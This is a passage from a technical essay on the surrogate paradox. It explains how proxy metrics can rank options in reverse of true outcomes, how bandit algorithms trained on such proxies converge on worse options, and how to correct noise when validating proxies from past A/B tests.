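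A study that records the treatment, the surrogate and the true endpoint can test the main criterion by estimating whether treatment still predicts deaths among patients with the same surrogate history. A small study may miss a real difference because too few patients died. Even if the surrogate passes, the result applies only to the treatments compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. This is a severe limitation for a learner that keeps receiving new options.

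Even a surrogate that meets both criteria exactly can show the paradox. Ma and colleagues give a linear example with an unmeasured common cause W. Leaving out the constants, and with A equal to 1 for the new option and 0 for the old one, the model is

P = A + W + noise
Y = −2A + P − 4W + noise,

where W and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The new option raises the proxy P by 1, and raising P by 1 raises the outcome Y by 1. But the option also has a direct effect of −2, so in total it lowers the outcome by 1. Given P and A, the best estimate of W is (P − A)/2. Substituting this for W gives an average outcome of −2A + P − 2(P − A) = −P. The option has dropped out, as Prentice's main criterion requires.

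An analyst who relied on the observed relationship would still predict the harm correctly, because higher proxy scores go with worse outcomes in the data. Someone who reasoned only from the fact that raising the proxy causes better outcomes would wrongly expect a benefit. Under Prentice's main criterion, the observed relationship between proxy and outcome is the same for every option, so an analyst can use it to calculate the effect on the outcome from the scores. Finding the sign of that effect from the average scores alone requires further assumptions.

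### Conditions that guarantee the sign

Three conditions are together enough to rule the paradox out. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, refer to Parast, Cai and Tian (2024) for such a set of assumptions, and Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, credit three sufficient conditions to earlier work by Wang and Taylor (2002). Let m₀(s) and m₁(s) be the average true outcomes among units with proxy score s under options 0 and 1. In terms of averages, the conditions are:

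- Higher scores throughout: for every threshold, at least as large a share of units scores above it under option 1 as under option 0.
- Rising outcomes: m₀(s) never falls as s increases.
- No loss at equal scores: m₁(s) is at least m₀(s) for every s.

The proof splits the effect on the outcome into two parts. If P₀ and P₁ are the scores under the two options and E denotes an average, then

y(1) − y(0) = E[m₁(P₁) − m₀(P₁)] + E[m₀(P₁) − m₀(P₀)].

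The first term compares outcomes at equal scores, and the equal-score condition makes it nonnegative. The second term is the gain in outcome from better scores, which is nonnegative under the other two conditions.

The split also explains why a high correlation between proxy and outcome does not rule out the paradox. In the earlier example of three options with a fixed bias, the correlation was 1 within each option. Moving from option 1 to option 3 raised the average score by 0.4, which alone would have improved the outcome by 0.4. But at any given score, the outcome was 0.8 worse under option 3 than under option 1, so the total effect was −0.4. The correlation within each option does not reflect this difference because it is calculated from that option's scores and outcomes only.

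The same conditions fail in the other examples. Among customers who open four notifications per week, those who get the old style are loyal and buy six times per year, while those who get the new style are occasional customers who buy nothing. People who click the price message buy 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the surprise message. The message that leads users to view either no pages or ten fails the requirement of higher scores throughout, because half its recipients view fewer pages than under the other message.

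A randomised experiment that records both the proxy and the outcome can test all three conditions, even if it doesn't show what effect the proxy itself has. The experiment needs units with similar scores under both options. But researchers with such data can estimate the option's effect on the outcome directly, so the conditions are useful mainly if they still hold where nobody has measured the outcome. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an option may violate them and still be better. VanderWeele's version, which Ma and colleagues describe, imposes similar requirements separately at each value of the common causes. If those causes are unmeasured, researchers have to justify the requirements from what they know about the mechanism.

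Yin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Novel criteria to exclude the surrogate paradox and their optimalities*, give criteria for ruling out the paradox using only observable quantities. The criteria are sufficient, so if the data meet them, the paradox is absent. They are also "almost necessary", meaning that if the data fail them, some process with the paradox could have produced exactly the same data. Failing the criteria therefore does not prove that an option is harmful.

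The two average effects guarantee little, even for a yes-or-no proxy and outcome with no bypass. For one person, let D be the effect of the proxy on the outcome and G the effect of the option on the proxy. Each is −1, 0 or 1, and the option's effect on that person's outcome is D × G. Since neither D nor G exceeds 1, (1 − D)(1 − G) cannot be negative, so D × G is at least D + G − 1. The option's average effect on the outcome is therefore at least the sum of the two average effects minus 1. This bound excludes harm only if the two average effects add up to at least 1, for example if the option raises the proxy by 60 percentage points and the proxy raises the outcome by 40. In the surprise-message example they add up to 0.13.

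### Harm to individuals behind a good average

An option can raise the average outcome and still harm many people. Ma and colleagues define the individual surrogate paradox by the share of people harmed. Suppose the option worsens the proxy for at most a share c₁ of people, and a higher proxy worsens the outcome for at most a share c₂. The individual paradox occurs if the option worsens the outcome for a share larger than c₁ + c₂. In the most extreme case, c₁ and c₂ are both zero, and the option harms some people even though it worsens nobody's proxy and a higher proxy harms nobody.

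They use the anticoagulant warfarin to illustrate how this might happen. It effectively prevents strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and preventing strokes prolongs life, but some patients have major bleeding that can kill them. In a constructed example with a yes-or-no proxy and outcome, neither link harms anyone and the option raises the share of people with a good outcome by three percentage points. Yet the option harms 23.5% of people, so it must help 26.5%. The example even meets Prentice's main criterion, because under both options 50% of people with a low proxy and 75% of those with a high proxy have a good outcome.

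Ma and colleagues found that only one of the existing criteria they examined excludes the individual paradox without further assumptions. It requires that the proxy have just two levels and that the option affect the outcome only through the proxy. Anyone the option harms then either has a worse proxy under it or is harmed by a better proxy, so the total harmed cannot exceed c₁ + c₂. With three or more levels, different people can be harmed by different steps between levels, and the guarantee fails.

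Even a perfect randomised experiment cannot show how many people an option harms, because nobody receives both options in the same situation. Suppose 60% of people have a good outcome under option 0 and 63% under option 1. Option 1 might harm anywhere from nobody to all of the 37% who have a bad outcome under it. Ma and colleagues derive narrower limits from the joint distribution of proxy and outcome and an assumed value of c₁. Knowing c₂ does not narrow these limits further, because c₂ concerns different proxy levels under the same option.

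The individual paradox matters when one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, as with deaths from bleeding, and when a contextual bandit chooses separately for different groups. It is not a mistake for a learner whose only objective is the average outcome. If c₁ and c₂ are zero and nobody in the population is harmed, nobody in any subgroup is harmed either, but a good average for the population does not rule out harm in a subgroup.

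### Carrying a surrogate to a new study

Researchers normally validate a surrogate in one study (Study A) so that they can use it in another (Study B), where they do not measure the true outcome. They can test the conditions that exclude the paradox only in Study A. Meeting those conditions there rules out the paradox in Study B only if the relationship between proxy and outcome stays the same, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely.

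Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how much the relationship would have to change before an apparent benefit became a harm. They estimate the curves m₀ and m₁ in Study A and generate many altered versions by adding smooth random deviations. They then apply each altered pair to the proxy scores from Study B to get a possible effect on the outcome. The resilience probability is the share of these effects that are negative, so a low value is reassuring despite the name.

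Two HIV trials illustrate this, each comparing a two-drug treatment with a three-drug treatment. The proxy was the change over 24 weeks in the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. Study A measured both in 830 patients, and Study B measured only the proxy in 352 patients. Of the simulated effects, 1.4% were negative, with a standard error about as large as the estimate.

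The 1.4% depends on how far the researchers let the curves move, so it is not an estimate of the chance that the three-drug treatment did harm. They set the variance of the deviations to 1.25 and the length scale, the range of scores over which a deviation persists, to 2. When they set both to 5, more than a tenth of the simulated effects were negative. Larger deviations make a reversal more likely, and so do longer ones, because a deviation that extends over most of the scale shifts nearly all patients' outcomes in the same direction instead of averaging out. A single earlier study provides no clear way to estimate these settings.

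Hughes and colleagues use several earlier trials to assess whether a proxy is reliable. For both the proxy and the outcome, they compute the probability that a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated one, counting ties as half. They accept the proxy if the difference between the two probabilities, pooled across trials, is reliably smaller than a chosen margin. If the difference in a new trial also stays within the margin, and the proxy's probability exceeds one half by more than the margin, then the outcome's probability must also exceed one half. They also recommend a prediction interval, which shows how large the difference might be in a new trial, because the pooled average can be small even when the difference varies widely between trials.

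Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take another approach, based on the worst case, in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. They look for the transformation of the proxy that best predicts individual treatment effects under the least favourable assumption about how a person's results under the two treatments are related. If the data are compatible with serious misalignment, the transformation shrinks towards zero, which amounts to ignoring the proxy. Their test case was fairly easy, since the proxy was the change in kidney function after 18 months and the outcome was the change in the same measure after two years.

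Liu and colleagues can apply the result to a population with a different mix of patients, but they assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics respond as before. Hsiao and colleagues let the responses change, but still need earlier data on both treatments to estimate their starting curves. A marketplace that adds a new message has no such data, because nobody has yet seen how many purchases the message brings at any level of clicks.

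## Bandit algorithms trained on a proxy

A clinical trial compares its options once, but a bandit algorithm uses each result to choose what to try next. If it learns from a misaligned proxy, it assigns more and more units to the option that the proxy overrates. Standard bandit theory can be used to calculate how fast this happens, and algorithms that are better by the usual measure settle on the wrong option sooner.

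### From proxy regret to true regret

A learner's regret depends only on how often it chooses each option. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R(T) = Σ Δ(a)·N(a), summed over the options a,

where Δ(a) is the gap between the best option's average reward and that of option a, and N(a) is the number of times the learner chooses a in T rounds. With a proxy, each option has two gaps. Its proxy gap g(a) is the distance between its average proxy score and the highest one, and its true gap Δ(a) is the same distance for the true outcome. The proxy gaps determine how often the learner chooses each option, but the true gaps determine what those choices cost.

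The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm is a standard way to keep regret low. It tries each option once, and from then on chooses the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the option's average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. After n tries of an option, the allowance is √(2·log(T²/δ)/n), where δ is a small number that sets how cautious the algorithm is. More tries shrink the allowance, and once twice the allowance is smaller than an option's gap, the algorithm is very unlikely to choose that option again. If the rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1, the expected number of times it chooses an option with gap g is at most

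8·log(T²/δ)/g² + 2.

This grows very slowly, because T appears only inside a logarithm. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) derives a logarithmic bound for a family of such algorithms. They explore each worse option only until their uncertainty about it falls below its gap.

If the algorithm learns from a proxy, the gap in this bound is the proxy gap. The algorithm therefore chooses the proxy-best option, the one with the highest average proxy score, in nearly all of the T rounds, and each other option only about log T times. If the proxy-best option is not truly the best, each round in which the algorithm chooses it adds its true gap to the true regret, which therefore grows in proportion to T. The same holds for slower learners, as long as their proxy regret per round tends to zero. Every choice of another option adds to proxy regret, so the share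 of rounds in which they choose the proxy-best option must approach 100%.

In the three-option example with fixed biases, options 1, 2 and 3 have proxy gaps of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and true gaps of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. With δ = 0.1, the bound implies that over a million rounds UCB chooses option 1 at most about 1,500 times and option 2 at most about 6,000 times on average. It therefore chooses option 3, the worst option, in more than 99% of rounds on average, and its expected true regret is at least 398,000, or about 0.4 per round. Choosing at random would give an expected true regret of 200,000, or 0.2 per round.

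In this example, each option's proxy gap and true gap add up to 0.4, so the true regret is 0.4·T minus the proxy regret. Any reduction in proxy regret therefore raises true regret by the same amount. A learner that chose at random for the first 100,000 rounds and then committed to option 3 would have a proxy regret of 20,000, more than ten times the most that UCB would be expected to incur. Its true regret would be 380,000, which is lower than UCB's expected true regret.

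Few real proxies mirror the true outcome this exactly. Faster convergence does more harm when the option that scores highest on the proxy is truly worse than the options the learner would otherwise have been trying. If that option is truly the best, true regret grows only as fast as log T, even when the proxy ranks all the other options wrongly. The amount of regret still depends on the proxy gaps. A learner can take a hundred times as many rounds to abandon an option that is 0.4 worse in truth but only 0.04 worse on the proxy as it would if the proxy gap were 0.4, because the bound on the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the square of the proxy gap.

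### Why more exploration does not help

More exploration does not fix a misaligned proxy, although too little exploration is the usual explanation when a bandit algorithm settles on a bad option. An unlucky start can make a good option look bad, and further tries would correct that estimate. With a misaligned proxy, further tries correct only the estimate of the average proxy score, which ranks the options wrongly even when it is accurate. In the three-option example, a learner that chooses at random in 10% of rounds forever loses 0.38 per round instead of 0.4, and it does slightly better only because it ignores the proxy in those rounds.

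A better algorithm cannot solve this problem if it records only the proxy and has no information about how the proxy relates to the outcome. Suppose one message gets twenty clicks per hundred sends and another gets ten. In one world, the first message brings two purchases per hundred sends and the second brings three. In another, the purchase rates are swapped but the click rates are the same. An algorithm that records only clicks will, on average, send the first message as often in one world as in the other, and likewise the second. Each send loses an expected 0.01 purchases in one world and none in the other, so over T sends the expected regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.01·T, and in at least one world the algorithm loses an average of 0.005 purchases or more per send. Choosing by coin toss loses an average of exactly 0.005 per send in both worlds, so no algorithm that records only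 clicks has a better worst case.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, study such problems in general under the name of partial monitoring. The learner knows in advance which loss and which signal go with each combination of action and circumstances, but after acting it sees only the signal, not the loss. They prove that every such problem with finitely many actions, circumstances and signals belongs to one of four classes, according to whether the lowest worst-case regret achievable over n rounds is zero or grows roughly as √n, as n^(2/3) or as n. They call the problems in the last class "hopeless". *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives two actions with the same feedback as an example.

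According to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025), a learner can escape the hopeless class without knowing how good each action is, as long as its observations let it estimate the difference in loss between any two actions. A marketplace, for example, would not need to know how many purchases each message brings if it could estimate how many more one message brings than another.

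Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the classes with a spam filter. The filter labels each email as spam or not spam, loses 1 for each mistake, and never finds out whether it was right, so the problem is hopeless. It becomes learnable if the filter can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c but reveals the truth. The achievable regret then grows roughly as √n when 0 < c ≤ 1/2, and as n^(2/3) when c > 1/2. A random guess loses only 1/2 on average, but an answer with a larger loss still makes the problem learnable because the filter needs it only occasionally. Algorithms that accept a loss to observe true outcomes rely on the same principle.

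### Why the mistake is hard to notice later

Most marketplaces eventually record purchases, even if the bandit algorithm does not use them, so an analyst could compare the messages' sales after a few months and find that the algorithm had chosen badly. By then, however, it will have sent almost everyone the same message. As *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) points out, an experimenter who puts all samples on one option learns nothing about the others. *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) cites a result by Simchi-Levi and Wang that makes this trade-off more exact. In the worst case, the product of the regret and the variance of the estimate is of constant order, so a learner that reduces one increases the other. When a learner trained on clicks reduces its regret in clicks, the marketplace gets less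 precise estimates of purchases.

The amount of evidence that remains depends on both the proxy gap g and the true gap Δ. For a given amount of noise, an analyst needs a number of units proportional to 1/Δ² to detect the true gap, and the learner provides a number proportional to (log T)/g². In the three-option example, options 1 and 3 differ by 0.4 on both the proxy and the true outcome. A hundred units of option 1 would be enough to reveal the mistake if someone recorded their true outcomes.

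The two messages are a harder case, since they differ by ten clicks per hundred sends but by only one purchase. Suppose the learner has sent the price message to 400 of its first million users. Those sends bring 12 purchases on average, compared with 8 if the price message sold no better than the surprise message. The standard deviation is about 3.4 purchases, so an analyst could easily mistake the difference for luck. Waiting would hardly help, because if the number of sends grows in proportion to log T, doubling it to 800 would take a trillion users. People often choose a proxy because it distinguishes the options quickly, but a learner trained on such a proxy collects the least data about the options it rejects.

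One precaution is to keep choosing messages at random for a small share of users. Every message then keeps producing purchase data, with only a moderate loss of sales if the share is small. The people running the learner can use this data to find out that clicks are misleading, although the learner itself will not improve if it still counts clicks.

### Tests with known outcomes

Lee and colleagues tested misaligned proxies in settings where they knew the true outcomes. In their simulation with a unit-level correlation of +0.77 and an option-level correlation of −1.0, maximising the proxy gave a success rate of 10%, compared with 20% for random choice and 30% for the best option. Relative to the best option, maximising the proxy lost 20 percentage points per round, twice the loss from random choice, as in the three-option example. The loss doubles because the options' success rates are evenly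 spaced, which puts the average for random choice halfway between the best and the worst.

The result held with 3, 5, 10 and 20 options. The option-level correlation ranged from −1.0 to −0.84, and maximising the proxy always gave a true outcome 50% lower than random choice did. But the researchers had built the reversal into the simulation, so it confirms where a learner will end up if the ranking is reversed and does not measure how often this happens in practice.

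Their forest-cover experiment used public data instead, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence in each of seven forest types. During training, the researchers weighted each type by (1/share)^γ, where share is the fraction of patches of that type. At γ = 0 every patch counts equally, and higher values give rare types more weight. The table lists the correlations and accuracies they report for the five values of γ.

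| Reweighting level γ | Option-level correlation | Unit-level correlation | Accuracy relative to always naming the most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | – | +50% |
| 1 | +0.64 | – | – |
| 2 | +0.21 | +0.32 | −27% |
| 3 | −0.14 | +0.05 | – |
| 4 | −0.82 | – | −83% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the option-level correlation detects the failure before launch and the unit-level correlation misses it, but the figures support a weaker claim. At level 2, choosing by confidence was already worse than the best fixed option, yet the proxy would have passed both checks. The two checks give different results only at level 3. Lee and colleagues describe the option-level correlation of −0.14 as significantly negative, but it is very weak, and "significantly" presumably means only that they had measured the averages of these seven types precisely.

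The positive correlation at level 2 is less surprising given how the policy compares with random choice. A random guess among seven types is right 14% of the time, while the most common type covers just under half the patches. At level 2, the policy was right for roughly 36% of patches, much better than random but worse than always choosing the most common type. At level 4, it was right for only about 8%, worse than both. A positive option-level correlation may correctly indicate that a proxy is better than random choice, but a marketplace that already knows a good message needs to know whether the proxy would lead to a better one.

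Lee and colleagues also simulated the speed of learning with two proxies that both favoured the truly best option, one available for every unit and the other for only 10% of units. Policies trained on the complete records were equally good with either proxy. When the researchers replayed the records step by step, as if the algorithm were learning while it chose, the more frequently observed proxy was ahead by 50 percentage points before the two converged. They recommend using the aligned proxy that is observed most often.

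For a misaligned proxy, the advice would have to be reversed, because more frequent observations bring the learner to the wrong option sooner. Yet a same-day signal that most users produce is very convenient. In another of the simulations, delaying the reward by 14 days kept the algorithm from converging within a 60-day window. A team that compares proxies mainly by how quickly a bandit algorithm learns from them may therefore choose a fast but misaligned one.

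### A marketplace's push messages

In the real push-message system described by Lee and colleagues, the bandit algorithm learned from the same-day signal whose correlation with later purchases and similar actions was about −0.8 across five messages. Five messages are too few to establish a reversal. If the two rankings were unrelated, a rank correlation at least this far from zero would occur 13% of the time (in 16 of the 120 possible orders). They also found that the correlation changed sign when they counted the signal over a longer period. Users' behaviour on the first day may be especially misleading, but with five messages the change could also be chance.

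After this analysis, the researchers ran a new test, again with five messages, using a reward that had passed their checks. The algorithm was LinUCB, a contextual version of UCB that predicts the reward of each option as a linear function of the user's features. A random 10% of the traffic received messages chosen uniformly at random, which let the researchers compare rewards. They found that a one-day reward would have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. The overall business result was null. The trained policy did 43% better than random assignment in one segment of users, but this finding was exploratory.

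Lee and colleagues attribute the null result to the messages, which performed about equally well in the segment that produced most of the purchases and similar actions. The regret formula supports this explanation, because the choice of reward can make little difference if all the true gaps are close to zero. But the explanation also weakens the apparent confirmation of their earlier finding. If the messages are nearly tied, their order after 25 days is mostly chance, and a one-day reward that orders them differently may not be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the 25-day ranking has little statistical power.

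A decisive test would randomly assign some users to a bandit algorithm trained on the old reward and others to one trained on the new reward, then compare purchases. Lee and colleagues did not run this test. Their deployment is a plausible example of a misaligned proxy in commercial use, but it provides no estimate of how much the proxy reduced purchases.

### Podcasts that listeners return to

Spotify's podcast data provide a clearer example, although the option-level correlation need not have been negative. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) wanted to find new shows that people would keep listening to. Their true outcome was the number of days a user listened to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. For half the shows, the average was between 2.6 and 4.6 days.

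The researchers simulated several bandit algorithms over 180 days with 200 new shows, using outcomes drawn from real listening records. One algorithm learned only from whether the user came back the day after first hearing the show. This proxy is part of the true outcome, because the next day is one of the 59 days. For the first month, this algorithm did about as well as the researchers' proposed method. After that, its regret per round stopped falling, and the algorithm concentrated on a few shows that were not the best.

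McDonald and colleagues attribute the plateau to poor alignment between next-day listening and the true outcome. The shows that brought the most people back the next day were apparently not the ones that brought them back most often over two months. They also call the proxy noisy, but noise in individual results tends to average out as data accumulate, so it would not explain a lasting plateau. The proxy might still have ranked most of the 200 shows roughly correctly, since regret can grow linearly whenever its top-ranked show is not the best one.

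Another algorithm waited for the full 59 days of data, so it chose blindly for the first two months and only then began to improve. The proposed remedy avoids this delay while still using the true outcome. The researchers used 200 older shows to estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day. A Bayesian filter, which updates a forecast as each new observation arrives, uses these relationships to predict a new show's average over all 59 days and the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm then draws one plausible value from each show's forecast and recommends the show with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, gives shows with uncertain forecasts a chance of being recommended because their draws vary more.

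With enough listeners, listening in the first eight days would account for half of the variation in average listening between shows, and listening in the first month would account for 95%. The method's regret was close to that of a hypothetical algorithm that received all 59 days of data immediately.

This method uses next-day listening only as evidence about the outcome, with a weight estimated from older shows. If a show brings people back the next day but then loses them, data from the following weeks lowers its forecast. The algorithm trained on the proxy doesn't use that later data, so its mistake can last as long as it runs.

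The remedy depends on the true outcome arriving eventually, and on new shows behaving like older ones. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) tested the second condition by replacing the estimates from older shows with uninformative starting values. The method then did about as well as waiting for the full outcome. In their main podcast simulation, the next-day algorithm was the only one whose regret did not appear to level off. The next-day algorithm also seemed less useful at the start than in the 2023 paper, since it did no better than the waiting algorithm in the first sixty days.

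Zhang and colleagues also simulated a catalogue of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest one every day. The waiting algorithm stopped improving after day 60 because the shows it had learned about were disappearing. The Bayesian method's regret was less than half that of either the waiting algorithm or the next-day algorithm. When the options change quickly, using a proxy may therefore be no worse than waiting for the true outcome, even if both are much worse than using a good forecast.

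Spotify then tested the forecasts in a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison system ignored listening records until they were sixty days old, so the experiment measured the value of early evidence, not the harm done by a next-day proxy. Neither system explored deliberately. The forecasts increased listening days per recommendation by over 50% for recently released shows and by 7% across all shows. First listens per recommendation fell slightly across all shows, so the new system would have seemed slightly worse if judged only by that measure. Spotify later adopted the method for its podcast recommendations.

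### Popular and niche items

A proxy can favour the wrong option on average even when it is right for every user. This happens in a model of a recommendation platform in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024). The platform repeatedly shows a user two items, and the user takes the more attractive one or neither. The proxy is engagement, or whether the user takes an item, and the true outcome is utility, or how much the user benefits from the choice.

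Each item is either popular or niche. Popular items have the same base value for everyone, for example 1. Niche items have a base value of (1 − p)/p for a share p of users, the fans, and −1 for everybody else, so their average value is zero. Ignoring both items also has a base value of zero. Random variation adds to the value of each alternative on each occasion. If the two items have base values v₁ and v₂ for a given user, then with S = e^(v₁) + e^(v₂),

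probability of engagement = S/(1 + S)
average utility = log(1 + S).

Both quantities rise with S. For any one user, the pair of items with higher engagement therefore also gives higher utility. But engagement cannot exceed 100%, while utility has no upper limit, so a few users who benefit enormously affect average utility far more than average engagement. When fans are very rare, the averages are as follows:

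| Items shown | Engagement | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One popular and one niche item | 75.5% | 2.41 |

Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement over time never shows a niche item, so the platform never learns who the fans are. Finding a fan can raise that user's engagement by at most 15.5 percentage points, while showing a niche item to anyone else lowers engagement by nine points. If there are few enough fans, the losses from searching for them outweigh the gains, however far ahead the platform plans.

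The comparison policy begins by showing one item of each type. It updates its estimate of the probability that the user is a fan, and switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below its starting value. A user who is not a fan takes the niche item only 9% of the time, so the policy usually identifies such users after one recommendation. Exploring therefore loses little engagement for a platform that values the long run. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy loses 0.12% of engagement and raises utility by 53.4%. With a discount factor of zero, where only the first recommendation counts, it loses 10.6% of engagement and raises utility by 29.3%.

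The policy observes which items people take, but not their utility. It can still improve on engagement maximisation because the model includes a known link between the proxy and the outcome, which the example with two possible worlds lacked. Users take what they value most, and the platform knows how much a fan gains. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a policy without this knowledge, which shows a mixture for a fixed number of rounds and then only the type that the user took more often. When the platform was patient, this policy also lost little engagement and greatly increased utility. Engagement and utility conflicted only when niche items appealed to sufficiently few users and benefited those users correspondingly more.

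The size of the gain depends heavily on how much the fans benefit. The average value of niche items stays at zero, so the rarer fans are, the more each one must value them. If one user in a thousand is a fan, that user gives niche items a base value of 999, compared with 1 for popular items. The 53% improvement follows from this assumption and is not an estimate for any real platform. The model also has only one kind of niche item and assumes that users never change their tastes or tire of what they like.

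## Finding the sign from past experiments, and how often it reverses

A large marketplace can often check its proxy against changes it has already tested. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to the current version of the platform or a changed one, and the treatment effect on any metric is the difference between the two groups' averages. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 such tests a year. If some of these tests recorded both clicks and eventual purchases, an analyst can plot each test's effect on purchases against its effect on clicks. A downward slope means that changes that increase clicks tend to reduce purchases.

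Such a plot is better evidence than comparing users who click with users who don't. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which methods that did not rely on the random assignment often misjudged the long-term effects and sometimes got the sign wrong. But the points on the plot are estimates, and their errors reintroduce the unit-level correlation that the analyst wanted to avoid.

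### How sampling noise can hide a negative relationship

Suppose that, by chance, one test puts a few more keen shoppers in the group that gets the change. That group will click more and buy more, even if the change does nothing. In another test, the control group gets the extra keen shoppers, and the change seems to reduce both clicks and purchases. If an analyst plots the estimated effects on clicks and purchases from many tests, these chance differences will make the points slope upward. The analyst can check this by randomly reassigning the users in each past test to its two groups and plotting the results again. The change can't have an effect in these placebo tests, but the effects on the two metrics will still appear to be related.

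The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let M be the number of users in each group, and let Ω be the average covariance of proxy and outcome among users in the same group. The chance errors in a group's two averages then have covariance Ω/M. A treatment effect compares two independent groups, and the covariances of their errors add up, so

Cov(estimated effects) = Cov(true effects) + 2Ω/M.

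This is the earlier formula with 4/n, in which n counted the users of both groups together.

Suppose changes that raise clicks tend to lower purchases, with a true covariance of −0.0001 between the two effects across tests. Among users, the covariance of clicks and purchases is +0.5, with both measured in standard deviations.

| Users per group | True covariance | Noise term | Covariance of the estimates |
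|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.0001 | +0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 10,000 | −0.0001 | +0.0001 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −0.0001 | +0.00001 | −0.00009 |

The correlation between the estimates changes sign at 10,000 users per group, where 2 × 0.5/M equals 0.0001. With smaller tests, the analyst would conclude that clicks are a good proxy. If the true effects on each metric have variance 0.0002, their true correlation is −0.5, but the estimates from tests with 2,000 users per group have a correlation of +0.33.

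Collecting more tests of the same size does not help, because the noise term depends on the number of users in each test, not on the number of tests. The analyst's estimate only gets closer to +0.0004.

### Removing the noise

Larger tests would solve the problem, but even a big firm has limited users to divide among its tests. Bibaut and colleagues therefore propose ways to correct the estimates from the tests a firm already has. The simplest is to subtract the noise term, 2Ω/M. A firm with millions of users can estimate Ω very precisely, and if Ω is about the same in every test, the subtraction leaves an unbiased estimate of the true covariance. If Ω varies between tests, the firm can use a jackknife instead, which multiplies each user's result only by the effect estimated from the other users in the test. The random variation in a user's result then affects only one factor in each product,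 so the noise term averages out. The jackknife takes a lot of computing because it processes individual users' records.

Their remaining method rescales the metrics so that the noise is equally large in every direction, then fits the line with the smallest perpendicular distances to the points. It is more precise in small tests, but it assumes that changes affect the outcome only through the proxies. If some changes also affect the outcome directly, the fitted slope can be wrong however many tests there are. Subtraction still works if these direct effects are unrelated, across tests, to the effects on the proxies. Even then, the slope predicts only the part of a new change's effect that goes through the proxy, so an alarming message could still reduce purchases by making users switch off notifications.

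Researchers examined 96 comparisons between a change and a control at Netflix. When they cut the data to one million users per test, the slope of the long-term metric on the short-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the bias in the covariance by a median of about 63%. They measured this bias against the corrected covariance from the full tests, so the result shows that the method gives similar answers at different sample sizes but doesn't check those answers independently. The noise also seems to have exaggerated a positive relationship rather than hidden a negative one. Their example of a reversal, in which clickbait raises clicks but reduces conversions, is a simulation.

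*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, by researchers at Google, corrects for noise with a hierarchical model. The model assumes that the true effects in all tests come from one normal distribution, and it estimates their covariance from the variation that sampling noise cannot explain. The next step is to predict how useful a proxy will be in a new test. If ρ is the correlation between the true effects on proxy and outcome, then

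quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects),

where the noise variance refers to the estimated effect on the proxy in the new test. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. In a small test, a precise metric with a moderate ρ may be better than a noisy one with a high ρ, while in a large test the noise matters less and ρ decides. The researchers combine several metrics by the mathematics investors use to choose a portfolio, which avoids giving a lot of weight to two metrics that largely duplicate each other.

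If the true effects are normally distributed around zero, the proxy's estimated effect has the same sign as the true effect on the outcome with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. In the example with a true correlation of −0.5, that probability is 43% with 2,000 users per group and 34% with 100,000, so the misaligned proxy gets the sign wrong more often in a larger test.

The researchers tried their method on 307 tests of a recommendation system. Among tests in which the long-term outcome moved significantly, they scored each proxy as the share in which it moved significantly in the same direction minus the share in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction. On tests not used for fitting, their combined proxy scored 0.67, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method of combining the same metrics. The most sensitive single metric moved significantly in 37% of all tests, twice as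 often as the combined proxy, but scored only 0.22. The combined proxy's quality was 0.30, which under the formula corresponds to the right sign in only about 60% of tests. This figure is less worrying than it seems because the formula gives tests with a negligible effect on the outcome as much weight as important ones.

Sensitive proxies are attractive because they give clear results quickly, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* reports that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less well it detected movements in the long-term goal. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) found a more serious problem. In tests where the better version was known, a metric built to maximise the average z-score (the effect divided by its standard error) sometimes favoured the worse version with statistical significance. A metric built to minimise p-values made fewer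 of these errors. A few very large effects can raise the average z-score even if other effects point the wrong way, whereas a p-value improves little once a result is already clear.

### Scoring decisions instead of correlations

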